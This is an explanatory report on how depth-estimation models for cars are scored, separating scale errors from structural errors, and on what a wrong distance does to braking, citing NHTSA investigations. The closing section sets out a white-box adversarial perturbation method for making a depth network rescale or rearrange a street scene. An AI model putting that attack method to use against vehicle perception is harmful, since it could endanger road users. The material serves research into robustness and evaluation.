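Let p be the predicted depth at a pixel and g the reference depth at the same pixel, usually from a laser scanner. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, compute the factor as

s* = the median of g/p over all pixels that have a reference depth.

A model that places everything at twice its true distance has s* = 0.5, and one that places everything at half its true distance has s* = 2. These errors are equal in size and opposite in sign on a logarithmic scale (−0.69 and +0.69), so ln s* is averaged rather than s*.

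Alignment means applying such a correction before scoring a prediction. Median scaling multiplies the prediction by one factor, which can be s* or median(g)/median(p), as used for the video version of Monodepth2. Scale-and-shift alignment replaces p with a·p + b, usually choosing a and b to minimize the sum of squared differences from the truth. For models that predict inverse depth, a·p + b is fitted to 1/g.

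Researchers then score the prediction, with or without alignment. Absolute relative error is the average of |p − g|/g, where p is the predicted depth and g is the true depth. The score δ1 is the share of pixels where p and g differ by a factor of less than 1.25.

In this example, five points have true depths of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m, and the second is on a car. Prediction A multiplies every depth by 1.1, prediction B changes only the car's depth, from 20 to 30 m, and prediction C adds 5 m to every depth.

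| | Predicted depths (m) | Error, unaligned | δ1, unaligned | Error after median scaling | Error after scale and shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11, 22, 33, 44, 55 | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 10, 30, 30, 40, 50 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 15.9% |
| C | 15, 25, 35, 45, 55 | 22.8% | 60% | 9.0% | 0% |

Without alignment, A and B have the same absolute relative error. Median scaling multiplies A by 1/1.1, which removes all of its error, but multiplies B by 1, which changes nothing. Scale-and-shift alignment removes all of C's error, even though C places the nearest object 50% too far away and makes the car appear to have 5 m more room than it does.

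Scale-and-shift alignment also makes B worse. The least-squares fit moves the other points to reduce the large error at the car. The nearest point, which was correct at 10 m, ends up at 7.5 m.

The split can also be made without choosing a median or a threshold. Let d be the logarithm of p/g at a pixel and μ the average of d over the image. Since the deviations d − μ add up to zero,

average of d² = μ² + average of (d − μ)².

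The first term on the right measures scale error, which rescaling by a single factor removes, and the second measures structural error. For A the second term is zero. For B, 20% of the error is scale and 80% is structure, because the moved car is one of the five points and shifts the average. Moving the car does not change the median, which is one reason Jiang and colleagues prefer it.

### Scores that cannot show a rescaling

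If an attack multiplies every predicted depth by k, the factor s* is divided by k, and the product s*·p stays the same. Scores computed after median scaling therefore cannot reveal the attack, whether k is 1.1 or 3. The same is true of scores computed after scale-and-shift alignment.

Unaligned δ1 reveals only some scale errors. If the structure is exactly right, δ1 is 100% for every scale factor between 0.8 and 1.25 and 0% outside that range. A model that multiplies all distances by 1.24 puts a car 50 m away at 62 m and still gets a perfect score. Unaligned absolute relative error grows with the size of the scale error, but it has no sign, and as A and B show, the same value can also come from an error of structure. It also weights the two directions unequally, since doubling every distance gives an error of 100% and halving every distance gives 50%.

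Published benchmarks differ in whether and how they correct a prediction's scale before scoring it. *SpatialBench* (2026) applies median scaling to each image before computing depth scores, unless otherwise stated. *UniMetric* (2026), which is about recovering metric scale, allows no rescaling, so a wrong scale counts against a model in every score. In *Spatial Arena*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) fit a scale factor and a constant offset to each image. They conclude that single-image depth is close to saturation on public benchmarks, where the best absolute relative error fell only from 5.5% to 4.9% in two years. Because the evaluation had already corrected the scale of the depth maps, this result doesn't show how well the same models estimate depth in metres.

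### How often current models get only the scale wrong

Jiang and colleagues tested 11 recent architectures on 4,406 pictures from seven datasets of indoor and outdoor scenes. They tested seven of the architectures both with and without the true camera intrinsics, for a total of 18 evaluations. They counted a picture as a failure if its unaligned δ1 was below 50% (fewer than half the pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth). MoGe-3 with intrinsics had the lowest failure rate, 7.7%, averaged over the datasets with equal weight.

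The 18 evaluations produced 15,085 failures. In 78.8% of these the structure was intact, meaning that δ1 was at least 90% after multiplying by s*. After that correction, 98.3% of the failures no longer counted as failures. The 98.3% is partly a result of how they define a failure, as they point out. A scale error of slightly more than 25% fails a whole picture, whereas a structural error has to leave half the pixels out of range. The logarithmic split has no such threshold and gives a similar answer, with 93% of the error on failed pictures coming from scale. Computing s* requires the true depths, which a car doesn't have, so a car could at best match this correction.

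The average of 7.7% is a poor estimate for roads. Two-thirds of all failures came from HAMMER, which consists of close-up views of tables, and DIODE, which mixes indoor and outdoor scans. On KITTI, MoGe-3 with intrinsics failed on 0.3% of the pictures, five of the other architectures failed on none, and only Depth Pro failed on more than 1%.

Without intrinsics, MoGe-3 failed on 43.1% of the same KITTI pictures, but most of these would have passed if the range that δ1 accepts were slightly wider. The average of ln s* corresponds to predicting about 80% of the true distance, which is right at the edge of that range. The error is also fairly constant from picture to picture, so one fixed factor would correct much of it. The MoGe-3 paper reported a δ1 of 85% on KITTI without intrinsics, instead of 55%. Jiang and colleagues write that MoGe-3's developers confirmed the discrepancy and recommend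 relying on what the released model reproduces.

A constant scale error and a fluctuating one can have the same average size. On HAMMER without intrinsics, MoGe-2 and UniK3D had almost equal average scale errors in the logarithmic split (0.101 and 0.108). MoGe-2's distances were too large about as often as too small, so no fixed correction would help. UniK3D mostly overestimated distances, and multiplying them by a constant factor would remove nearly half of its error.

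On DDAD, a second driving dataset, errors of scale were only barely the majority of failures. The structure was flawed in 48% of the failures over all 18 evaluations, compared with 5% on KITTI. When given the intrinsics, nine of the 11 architectures failed on at most 3.2% of the DDAD pictures. The hardest pictures show open ground. In one of them, the depth of the ground goes from about 8 m to 113 m within a few rows of pixels. The laser returned depths for only 2 to 4% of the pixels in these pictures, all of them on the ground.

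The content of a scene can change the scale of a model's depth estimates without changing their structure. For HAMMER, a robot arm filmed a table twice along the same path, once with the table empty and once with objects on it. Adding the objects reduced the scale error of 10 of the 11 models and lowered the average failure rate from 49% to 30%. The improvement was almost the same when Jiang and colleagues computed the scale factor from the background alone, so the objects changed the models' scale for the whole scene.

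Printed patterns had the opposite effect. In another set of recordings, a camera filmed a board about 1 or 2 m away, either bare or with printed surfaces and posters. In the four recordings with print, all 11 models underestimated the distance, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. They still got the shape of the board nearly right, so their predictions would have had excellent aligned scores. The posters were not designed to fool a network. However, the print may not be the only cause, because the recordings with and without it were separate handheld ones, and a board at 2 m is very different from a street.

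When at least six architectures failed on the same picture, an average of 92% of the failing ones erred in the same direction. Agreement between two single-image networks is therefore weak evidence that their scale is right, at least on difficult pictures, though none of the pictures in this comparison came from KITTI.

### A few bad pixels can spoil the alignment

Separating the two errors depends on finding the right scale factor, and common ways of fitting it are fragile. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *BenchDepth* with artificial data. They filled a 500 by 500 grid with random depths between 0 and 10, used a copy as the prediction, and added an error to one square corner of the copy. As they shrank the corner, they enlarged the error to keep the total error about the same. Without alignment, δ1 rose as fewer cells were wrong, as it should. After a least-squares fit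 of scale and shift, the trend was completely different, because a few huge errors pulled the fit away from the correct cells. RANSAC, which fits many small random samples and keeps the fit that matches the most points, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

At the smallest corner, the added errors reached 2,500 on depths of at most 10. These errors are extreme, but real models produce similar ones. Jiang and colleagues examined one outdoor picture in which a model had put 0.1% of the pixels at its upper limit of 1,000 m. The median gave s* = 0.80, a moderate error. The alignment method in MoGe's evaluation software, which gives more weight to pixels that the model places too far away, gave s* = 0.0034 and would have put a wall 20 m away at 7 cm. Over all 18 evaluations, that method produced 872 apparent failures of structure, compared with 274 for the median.

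The ratio of medians has a different weakness, because it never compares a pixel with its own reference depth. Suppose prediction B had moved the car to 45 m instead of 30 m. The median predicted depth would then be 40 m and the median true depth 30 m, so the method would multiply every predicted depth by 0.75. The four correct points would become 25% too near, and the absolute relative error would rise from 25% to 34%. The median of g/p would still be 1.

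Chen and colleagues found that aligning in the wrong quantity (depth, for a model that predicts inverse depth) nearly tripled the model's measured error. For two other models, a plain least-squares fit gave errors 55 to 59% higher than a fit that limits the influence of outliers. The predictions were identical, so these differences come from the evaluation alone. They are larger than the gap between most competing models.

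Li and colleagues propose evaluating depth models without alignment. They fed the unaligned output of eight models into other programs, including a stereo matcher and a program that fills gaps in laser depth, and ranked the models by how much the results improved. Models that predict inverse depth up to a factor and a constant did better than most of those that predict metres. This ranking may reflect usefulness well, but it cannot replace a measurement of s* because a model without metric scale can rank first.

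### Changing one thing in the scene

In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) built computer-generated scenes in which they could change one property at a time. Each scene's object of interest was a chair, desk, cabinet, fish or cactus. They applied 12 kinds of change to 38 scenes and tested nine models.

Camera changes were among the hardest for the models. The dolly zoom, in which the camera moves and changes its focal length so that the object stays the same size in the picture, made the models' errors vary about three times as much as changes of lighting did. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis gave the highest average error of all. The zoom test described earlier measured a change of scale, but Nugent and colleagues aligned each prediction to the ground truth before scoring it, so they measured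 distortion of the object's shape. A different focal length can evidently cause both scale errors and shape errors.

Resizing the object was among the easiest changes for the models to handle. The study enlarged the object and moved the camera so that the object covered exactly the same pixels, then fitted the alignment to the object's own pixels, which removed any error in its distance. The result shows that the models kept the shape of a chair when the chair grew, but not whether they placed it at the right distance. The study also contains no road scenes.

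### One object rescaled alone

Suppose an attack multiplies the depths of one car by 1.5 and leaves the street unchanged. This only rescales the car itself, but it changes the car's position relative to everything else, so it is a structural attack by the definition used here. Prediction B is the simplest example, though in a real picture the car takes up a much smaller share of the pixels. If it covers 1% of the scored pixels and moves from 20 to 30 m, the picture's absolute relative error rises by half a percentage point and δ1 falls by one percentage point. These changes are smaller than the ordinary difference between two models, even though the error could cause a collision.

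A large object creates the opposite problem. Suppose three of five points lie on a lorry 20 m ahead, and the other two lie on the road at 10 and 50 m. If an attack changes the lorry's predicted depth to 30 m, median scaling multiplies every prediction by 2/3. This puts the lorry back at 20 m and shifts the road points to 6.7 and 33 m. The evaluation then reports a large scale error and some error in the road's depth, although the attack changed only the lorry's depth.

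Scale-and-shift alignment can completely hide even a structural attack. If a picture contains only a car at 20 m and a wall at 50 m, and the attack makes the car appear to be at 30 m, a scale of 1.5 and a shift of −25 m restore both true depths, since 1.5 × 30 − 25 = 20 and 1.5 × 50 − 25 = 50. Real scenes contain more than two distances, but in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) found a strong effect of this kind in 95 synthetic scenes. They distorted true depth maps in controlled ways and compared how strongly each score reacted, relative to unaligned absolute relative error. After alignment of inverse depth, the score's relative response was 0.60 when they tilted all surfaces but only 0.09 when they rescaled a foreground object alone.

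Missing reference depths can also hide a misplaced object. In a DIODE picture of trees in front of buildings, MoGe-2 got the outlines right but placed the buildings much too close to the trees. Only 16% of the pixels had a reference depth, mostly on the buildings, and the aligned δ1 was still 88%. In two similar pictures with different reference-depth coverage, the same kind of mistake lowered the aligned δ1 to 13% and 34%.

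Computing the ratio of predicted to true depth separately for each object and for the background distinguishes an error of scale from an error of structure. If the car and the road both come out at 1.5 times their true distance, the whole scene has been rescaled. If only the car does, its predicted position is wrong relative to the road, which is an error of structure.

### A factor that varies across the image

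An error of scale is harder to tell from an error of structure when the scale factor changes gradually across the image. Suppose the factor rises steadily from 1.05 at the left edge to 1.55 at the right. A flat wall 20 m away and facing the camera appears 21 m away on the left and 31 m away on the right, so it seems to slant away from the car.

The median factor is 1.3, and after dividing by it every pixel lies within 20% of the truth. Aligned δ1 is therefore 100%, while unaligned δ1 is 40%. By the thresholds of Jiang and colleagues, this would be a failure of scale with intact structure, although the wall has visibly turned. The distortion does show in the aligned absolute relative error, which is nearly 10%, and in the logarithmic split, which is 84% scale error and 16% structure error. Prediction C is a similar case, in which the factor falls from 1.5 at 10 m to 1.1 at 50 m.

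Such errors are plausible because some models estimate the scale factor region by region. UniDAC does this, and FoundationGeo predicts a separate factor for every pixel. For these models, a single s* is only a summary. A map of p/g over the picture gives much more detail. It is uniform for a pure rescaling, slopes for a gradual distortion, and has a sharp-edged patch where one object has moved.

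## What a wrong distance does to a moving car

A wrong depth map causes a collision only if several other things also go wrong. The argument that a wrong depth map will lead to a collision has five premises, and each is open to an objection.

1. The depth map places the obstacle too far away. An average error over the whole picture doesn't establish this, because the error may lie mostly on buildings beside the road.
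2. The car compares that distance with a length in metres, such as its stopping distance. It might brake by time to collision instead, which needs no metres.
3. The error lasts. Driving software follows objects over many frames and can discard a reading that doesn't fit the others.
4. The delay is longer than the car can afford. A car that keeps enough distance in reserve stops anyway.
5. Nothing else prevents the crash. Radar, a separate emergency-braking system or the driver may still do so.

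How far an attack can shift an obstacle's estimated distance has to be measured, and the results differ between attacks on pixels and attacks with real objects. The rest of the argument can be examined by calculating what the car does for an assumed error.

### Braking too late

A car travels at 25 m/s (90 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The driver or the system takes 1 s to react, during which the car covers 25 m. The car then brakes at a steady 6 m/s². Braking from speed v at a rate a takes a distance of v²/(2a) = 625/12 = 52.1 m, so the total stopping distance D is 77.1 m. A car with no safety margin starts to react when its distance reading falls to 77.1 m.

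If every distance reads k times too far, the true distance at that moment is only D/k. With k = 1.1 it is 70.1 m. After the reaction, 45.1 m remain for braking, and the square of the speed at the lorry is 625 − 12 × 45.1 = 84, which gives 9.2 m/s. The general formula is

impact speed = √(2aD(1 − 1/k)),

as long as the car starts braking before it hits the lorry. In this example that holds for k up to about 3.1. Beyond that, the car hits the lorry at its full 25 m/s.

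| Distances read too far by | True distance when the reaction starts | Impact speed, steady braking | Impact speed, braking adjusted on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 75.6 m | 4.3 m/s (15 km/h) | practically zero |
| 10% | 70.1 m | 9.2 m/s (33 km/h) | 2.3 m/s (8 km/h) |
| 30% | 59.3 m | 14.6 m/s (53 km/h) | 9.6 m/s (35 km/h) |
| 100% | 38.5 m | 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) | 20.2 m/s (73 km/h) |

Impact speed grows with the square root of the distance error, so small errors do more harm than their size suggests. A 2% error, which results from using KITTI's focal length from the wrong day, is one fifth the size of a 10% error but causes about half the impact speed.

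Assuming steady braking is pessimistic because a real system keeps measuring and can brake harder as the gap closes. The last column assumes that, after the reaction time, the car applies the deceleration calculated from its latest distance reading, v²/(2 × reading), up to a limit of 8 m/s². With a 10% scale error, the car starts braking at 6.3 m/s², reaches the limit about 3 m before the lorry, and hits it at little more than walking pace. With a 30% error, it reaches the limit 19 m before the lorry. Continuous measurement therefore prevents most of the harm from a small scale error, even though every reading is still wrong, but much less of the harm from a large one.

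A safety margin also helps. To tolerate distances overestimated by a factor of k, the car must start reacting when the reading is kD, which is 7.7 m earlier for a 10% error and 23 m earlier for a 30% error. If its distances are correct, this margin always makes it brake earlier than it needs to.

A car has more margin for distance errors when following another car than when approaching a stationary one. At 25 m/s, a 2 s gap is 50 m. If both cars can brake equally hard, the one behind needs only the 25 m it covers during a 1 s reaction time. If it overestimates distances by 10%, it keeps a true gap of 45.5 m instead of 50 m, and the gap would shrink to 25 m only if it overestimated them by a factor of 2. The car behind needs a larger gap if it brakes less hard than the one ahead, for example because it is heavily loaded.

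### What a common factor leaves intact

The effect of a rescaled depth map depends on what the software does with it. Suppose the car is still approaching at 25 m/s and takes a picture every 0.1 s. The lorry is 50 m away in one picture and 47.5 m away in the next. If all depths are 10% too large, the readings are 55 m and 52.25 m. At the second picture, the software could compute any of the following.

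| Quantity | How the car computes it | Correct depths | Depths 10% too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | change in depth / 0.1 s | 25 m/s | 27.5 m/s |
| Time to collision | depth / closing speed from depth | 1.9 s | 1.9 s |
| Time to collision | depth / speed from the wheels | 1.9 s | 2.1 s |
| Deceleration needed | (speed from the wheels)² / (2 × depth) | 6.6 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |
| Deceleration needed | (closing speed from depth)² / (2 × depth) | 6.6 m/s² | 7.2 m/s² |

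Time to collision is the time until contact if neither vehicle changes speed. When the distance and closing speed are both calculated from estimated depth, the factor k cancels because kZ/(kV) = Z/V. When the speed is measured at the wheels instead, k does not cancel, and the estimated time is kZ/V.

In the last row, the car also takes its speed from the inflated depths, so it overestimates the deceleration it needs and brakes too early rather than too late. For such a car, a factor below 1 is dangerous. If it underestimated all distances by 10%, it would start to react 71.9 m from the lorry instead of 77.1 m and hit it at 7.9 m/s. Cars measure their own speed from the wheels, so this matters chiefly for estimating the speed of other moving vehicles.

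Time to collision can't fully replace distance. A lorry 47.5 m ahead that the car approaches at 25 m/s and one 9.5 m ahead that it approaches at 5 m/s are both 1.9 s away. With the reaction time and braking assumed above, the car needs 77.1 m to stop in the first case, which is more than it has, but only 7.1 m in the second. To decide whether 1.9 s is enough, the software needs a speed or a distance in real units. If the obstacle is stationary, the wheels provide the speed, and 1.9 s × 25 m/s gives the true 47.5 m whatever the depth map's scale. Time to collision also misses the danger when two cars travel nose to tail at the same speed, because it is infinite until one of them brakes.

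Steering has the same problem as braking. Multiplying every distance by the same factor k keeps the direction of each object and the order of their distances correct, but it also changes the estimated width of gaps, while the car's width stays the same. With k = 1.1, a 1.8 m gap is estimated at 1.98 m, so a car 1.9 m wide appears to fit through it when it cannot.

### When the factor changes from frame to frame

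Measurements that a common scale factor doesn't change, such as time to collision, are reliable only if the factor stays the same between pictures. Suppose the car ahead stays 50 m away and the factor jumps from 1.0 to 1.1 within 0.1 s. The measured distance rises from 50 m to 55 m, so the car appears to recede at 50 m/s. If the factor drops back just as quickly, the car appears to approach at 50 m/s from 50 m away, which gives a time to collision of 1 s. The first jump could make the software ignore a real danger and the second could trigger an emergency stop, although neither distance is wrong by more than 10%.

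For a gradual change, let k′ be the rate at which the factor grows. The reading kZ then shrinks at kV − k′Z, where V is the true closing speed, and dividing by the reading gives

1/(time to collision as read) = 1/(true time to collision) − k′/k.

A car closing at 25 m/s on an obstacle 50 m away will hit it in 2 s. If the estimated distance is the true distance times a factor that grows by 10% per second, the computed time to collision is 1/(0.5 − 0.1) = 2.5 s. The factor would have to grow by 50% per second for the estimated distance to stop shrinking.

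Tracking software can guard against sudden jumps. A change in relative speed of 50 m/s within 0.1 s is an acceleration of 500 m/s², about fifty times what a car can do, so the software can reasonably discard the reading. A slow drift is harder to reject. If the factor grows by 1% per second, a car 50 m ahead seems to pull away at only an extra 0.5 m/s, which is ordinary. After ten seconds, all measured distances are 10% too large.

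### Time to collision without a depth map

A single camera can also measure time to collision directly from how fast an object grows in the picture. The pinhole formula gives an object of true width L an image width of w = fL/Z. Its growth per second is w′ = fLV/Z², so

w/w′ = Z/V.

The focal length, the true width and the distance cancel out of the calculation of time to collision. On the KITTI camera, a car 1.8 m wide covers 26.0 pixels at 50 m and 27.3 pixels at 47.5 m. If the distance closes by that much in 0.1 s, the width in the image grows by 5.26%, and the time to collision at that closing speed is 0.1/0.0526 = 1.9 s.

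David Lee, a psychologist, argued in *A Theory of Visual Control of Braking Based on Information about Time-to-Collision* (1976) that drivers can control their braking this way. The rate at which the time to collision changes shows whether they are braking hard enough. With Z shrinking at V and V shrinking at a, the rate of change of Z/V is

aZ/V² − 1.

A car at speed V, braking at a constant rate a, stops before an obstacle at distance Z if V²/(2a) is no more than Z, or equivalently if aZ/V² is at least ½. The time to collision, Z/V, changes at a rate of aZ/V² − 1, so the car stops in time if the time to collision falls by no more than half a second per second. At 50 m and 25 m/s with braking at 6 m/s², the rate is −0.52, so the driver has to brake slightly harder.

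*Forward Collision Warning with a Single Camera* (Dagan, Mano, Stein and Shashua, 2004) describes a collision warning system built on the same principle. The system uses the size and position of vehicles in the image to calculate the time to contact and to determine whether the vehicles are on a collision course, without reconstructing the scene in three dimensions. An attack that only changes the scale of a depth map would not affect such a warning.

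This method is sensitive to small measurement errors. In the example above, the vehicle ahead grew by 1.4 pixels between frames, and an error of half a pixel in that growth changes the result from 1.9 s to 1.4 s or 3.0 s. Over half a second, the growth is 8.7 pixels and the same error changes the result by only about 0.1 s, but the car travels 12.5 m in that time. The method also has to find the vehicle and its edges first. If an attack or sun glare prevents the software from detecting the vehicle, the method cannot measure its growth.

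### Distances that read too short

A car that underestimates distances brakes early or needlessly. If every estimate is 0.9 times the true distance, the car approaching the lorry reacts at 85.6 m and stops 8.6 m short of it. When following another car, it keeps a gap of 55.6 m instead of 50 m. Passengers may not notice. An error of structure can be much worse, since an overhead sign or a shadow that appears as an obstacle 30 m ahead can trigger full braking on an empty road.

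The danger is then being hit from behind. If a car slows down by Δv and the driver behind does the same t seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by Δv × t. If both cars brake equally hard from 25 m/s to a stop and the driver behind takes 1 s to react, the gap shrinks by 25 m, so a driver following closer than that hits the car ahead.

American regulators have investigated several cases of unexpected braking. None involved an attacker, and nobody has shown that a wrong depth map caused them, but they illustrate the effects of needless braking on real roads. One concerned 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars of model years 2021 and 2022. According to *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's closing document, drivers typically complained that the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds while adaptive cruise control or another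 assistance function was on. By the formula above, such a loss of speed shortens the gap to the car behind by 4.5 to 9 m if that car's driver reacts within a second. That is tolerable at a normal following distance, and the agency identified no collisions among about 25,900 incidents. It closed the case in June 2026 without requiring anything of Tesla, but reserved the right to reopen it.

Many of those complaints described sunny roads with shadows across them. In van Dijk and de Croon's experiment, black triangles pasted onto a road appeared as obstacles in MonoDepth's output, which suggests one way this could happen. NHTSA does not give a technical cause, but it notes that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's change in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla issued software updates in early 2022, and the number of incidents fell to 45 in 2024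 and 19 in 2025.

Other makers' systems have had more serious consequences. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the agency had received 2,876 complaints about emergency braking in Hondas, and that 47 crashes and 93 incidents involving injuries may have been related. The investigation covered about three million vehicles, including the Accord and CR-V. In July 2026, Honda offered new software for certain older Accords and CR-Vs because programming faults could make them slow down unexpectedly, according to *Product Update*, a notice to its dealers (Blank, 2026).

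Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in May 2026 because, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026), software in the front camera activates the brakes too early. Hyundai knew of 376 reports, including four in which a closely following vehicle rear-ended the braking car. The Brake Report describes the fault as increased sensitivity to the proximity of objects ahead. That description is equally consistent with a camera that underestimates distances and with a program that brakes too far from an object whose distance the camera has read correctly.

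### What the American rule requires

Requiring cars to brake earlier and harder may also make them brake needlessly more often, which is part of the dispute over the American rule. NHTSA adopted that rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024. It requires all new cars and light trucks to have forward collision warnings and automatic emergency braking that respond to both vehicles and pedestrians. In tests, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. It must brake for imminent collisions with vehicles at up to 90 mph and with pedestrians at up to 45 mph, and it must detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

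Complete avoidance leaves little tolerance for a wrong scale. Automatic braking has no human reaction time, so if the system starts at the last possible moment, the formula for the impact speed reduces to

v√(1 − 1/k),

and the strength of the brakes drops out. With distances 10% too far, a car would arrive with 30% of its original speed, which is 19 mph from 62 mph. To pass, it has to measure distance accurately, brake with a margin, or adjust its braking on the way.

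Manufacturers objected from the beginning. In November 2024 NHTSA clarified the warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but rejected the other requests for changes, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The industry's main association went to court in January 2025. The court suspended the case the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

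On 24 November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that preliminary tests on model year 2025 cars showed difficulties at high speed and in low light. According to the notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency fears that manufacturers could otherwise be unable to certify, and therefore sell, their cars. The agency has also invited evidence that unexpected braking poses a significant risk, according to SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes*. Until the agency adopts the change, the 2029 deadline remains in force. The requirements cover ordinary traffic, including in darkness, and none that these articles describe concerns deliberate interference with a sensor.

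### Obstacles that disappear in glare and dust

A separate NHTSA investigation concerns cars that failed to brake. It covers an estimated 3.2 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 with four crashes. By March 2026, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Glare, fog and airborne dust had impaired the cameras, and again no attacker was involved.

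NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly. In the crashes the agency reviewed, it gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla, a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

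Omitting a vehicle from the system's picture of the road is an error of structure. Correcting the scale would not have restored the vehicle, and neither kind of time to collision would have helped. The crashes therefore support the claim that a missing obstacle can lead to a collision, at least for a system that relies on cameras alone. They provide no evidence about what happens when the system detects every object but overestimates the distances.

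In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) for more detailed figures on how far away the system can detect and classify objects, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. The performance figures requested do not include how accurately the system measures distance. The agency also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras.

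### Whether the error reaches the brakes

Many attack experiments measure only the output of one network, so the effect on the car has to be inferred. Two that went further concern object detection rather than depth, but they show how much an attack's effect can change between the network's output and the car's braking.

In *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (2020), Jia, Lu and colleagues included the tracking stage in their analysis. A tracker keeps predicting an object's position for a while when the detector misses it. They found that an attack aimed only at the detector had to succeed more than 98% of the time before it affected the tracker, and no attack known then was that reliable. They then designed an attack that makes the tracker give the object a false direction of movement. It succeeded nearly always with about three altered frames, compared with at most 25% for attacks on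 the detector alone.

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector would make a complete driving system break the traffic rule. None of the representative earlier attacks did. Their designers had assumed unrealistic sizes for the sign in the picture and had not modelled how the car moves and reacts as it approaches. When Wang and colleagues used realistic sizes and modelled the car's behaviour, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

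A depth attack might get through tracking more easily than an attack that hides a stop sign, because multiplying every distance by the same factor keeps the distances consistent with each other. The object would appear to move smoothly, and nothing in its motion would cause the tracker to reject it. But this is an inference from the geometry, and it assumes that the attack keeps the factor constant as the car approaches and the image changes.

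How a depth map affects braking also differs between cars, and manufacturers publish little about it. NHTSA describes FSD as projecting a path from traffic signals and signs, vehicles, pedestrians and the road, but that description doesn't establish whether FSD uses a depth map. More than one system can also control a car's brakes. In the Teslas that slowed unexpectedly, the emergency-braking system works independently of cruise control and was not at fault. An error in only one of these systems need not affect the other, although in a car with only cameras both depend on the same images.

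Tesla is the clearest example in 2026 of a manufacturer that relies only on cameras for driver assistance. Subaru's EyeSight has long used a stereo pair of cameras behind the windscreen. Waymo's robotaxis carry radar, and TAG24's *Tesla's "self-driving" systems under increased scrutiny as regulator expands probe* reports that they use laser scanners in addition to cameras. Radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, so, like a laser scanner, it isn't affected by a camera's scale error. Whether these sensors correct that error depends on what the software does when their distances differ from the cameras'.

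In most of these cars the driver is the last safeguard. Tesla drivers whose cars slowed for no reason usually overrode the system by pressing the accelerator. In the poor-visibility crashes, NHTSA suspects drivers may not have known the system had reached its limits, so they had little reason to take over in time. On 3 September 2026 Tesla put the first of its Cybercab robotaxis into commercial service in Austin, Texas. The Cybercab has no permanently attached steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), so a passenger who sees an obstacle cannot brake for it.

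## Small pixel changes that rescale a scene or rearrange it

The braking examples assumed a distance error of a given size, but only experiments can show whether an attacker can produce one. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) tested both rescaling and structural attacks on the same network, Monodepth2, with the same method. Wong and colleagues made changes to street images that people hardly ever notice, and these caused Monodepth2 to move the whole scene nearer or farther, mirror it, or leave out a cyclist. The results are dated because newer models have long overtaken Monodepth2, but the study is still the most direct comparison of the two kinds of attack.

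The attacker in this study has the network's weights and edits the digital image after the camera takes it. Attacks that use objects or light in the street have different constraints.

### Choosing a false depth map

The attacker first decides which depth map the network should return, and this map is the target. To rescale a scene by a fraction α, the target is

target = (1 + α) × clean prediction,

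where the clean prediction is the network's output for the unaltered picture. With α = 0.10 everything moves 10% farther away, and with α = −0.10 everything moves 10% closer. The attacker then looks for a perturbation v that makes the network return the target for the altered picture, without changing any pixel value by more than ξ. The search tries to reduce a single number, the loss:

loss = average over the pixels of |prediction − target| / target.

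This is the absolute relative error, with the target in place of the laser's distances. Because of the division, an error of 1 m at 10 m counts as much as an error of 5 m at 50 m. The search starts with v = 0 and repeats three steps:

1. Clip v, so that any value above ξ becomes ξ and any value below −ξ becomes −ξ.
2. Run the network on the picture plus v and calculate the loss.
3. Calculate how the loss responds to each pixel value, and change v slightly in the direction that lowers it.

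After 500 rounds, a final clipping step keeps v within the bound. The change to each pixel value is proportional to its influence on the loss, whereas the fast gradient sign method changes every value by the same amount. Wong and colleagues found that 800 or 1,000 rounds gave little improvement. One run of Monodepth2 took 22 milliseconds on their graphics card, so attacking one picture took about 12 seconds. They used 200 KITTI street scenes, reduced to 640 by 192 pixels, with labels that assign each pixel to a category and, where possible, to an individual object.

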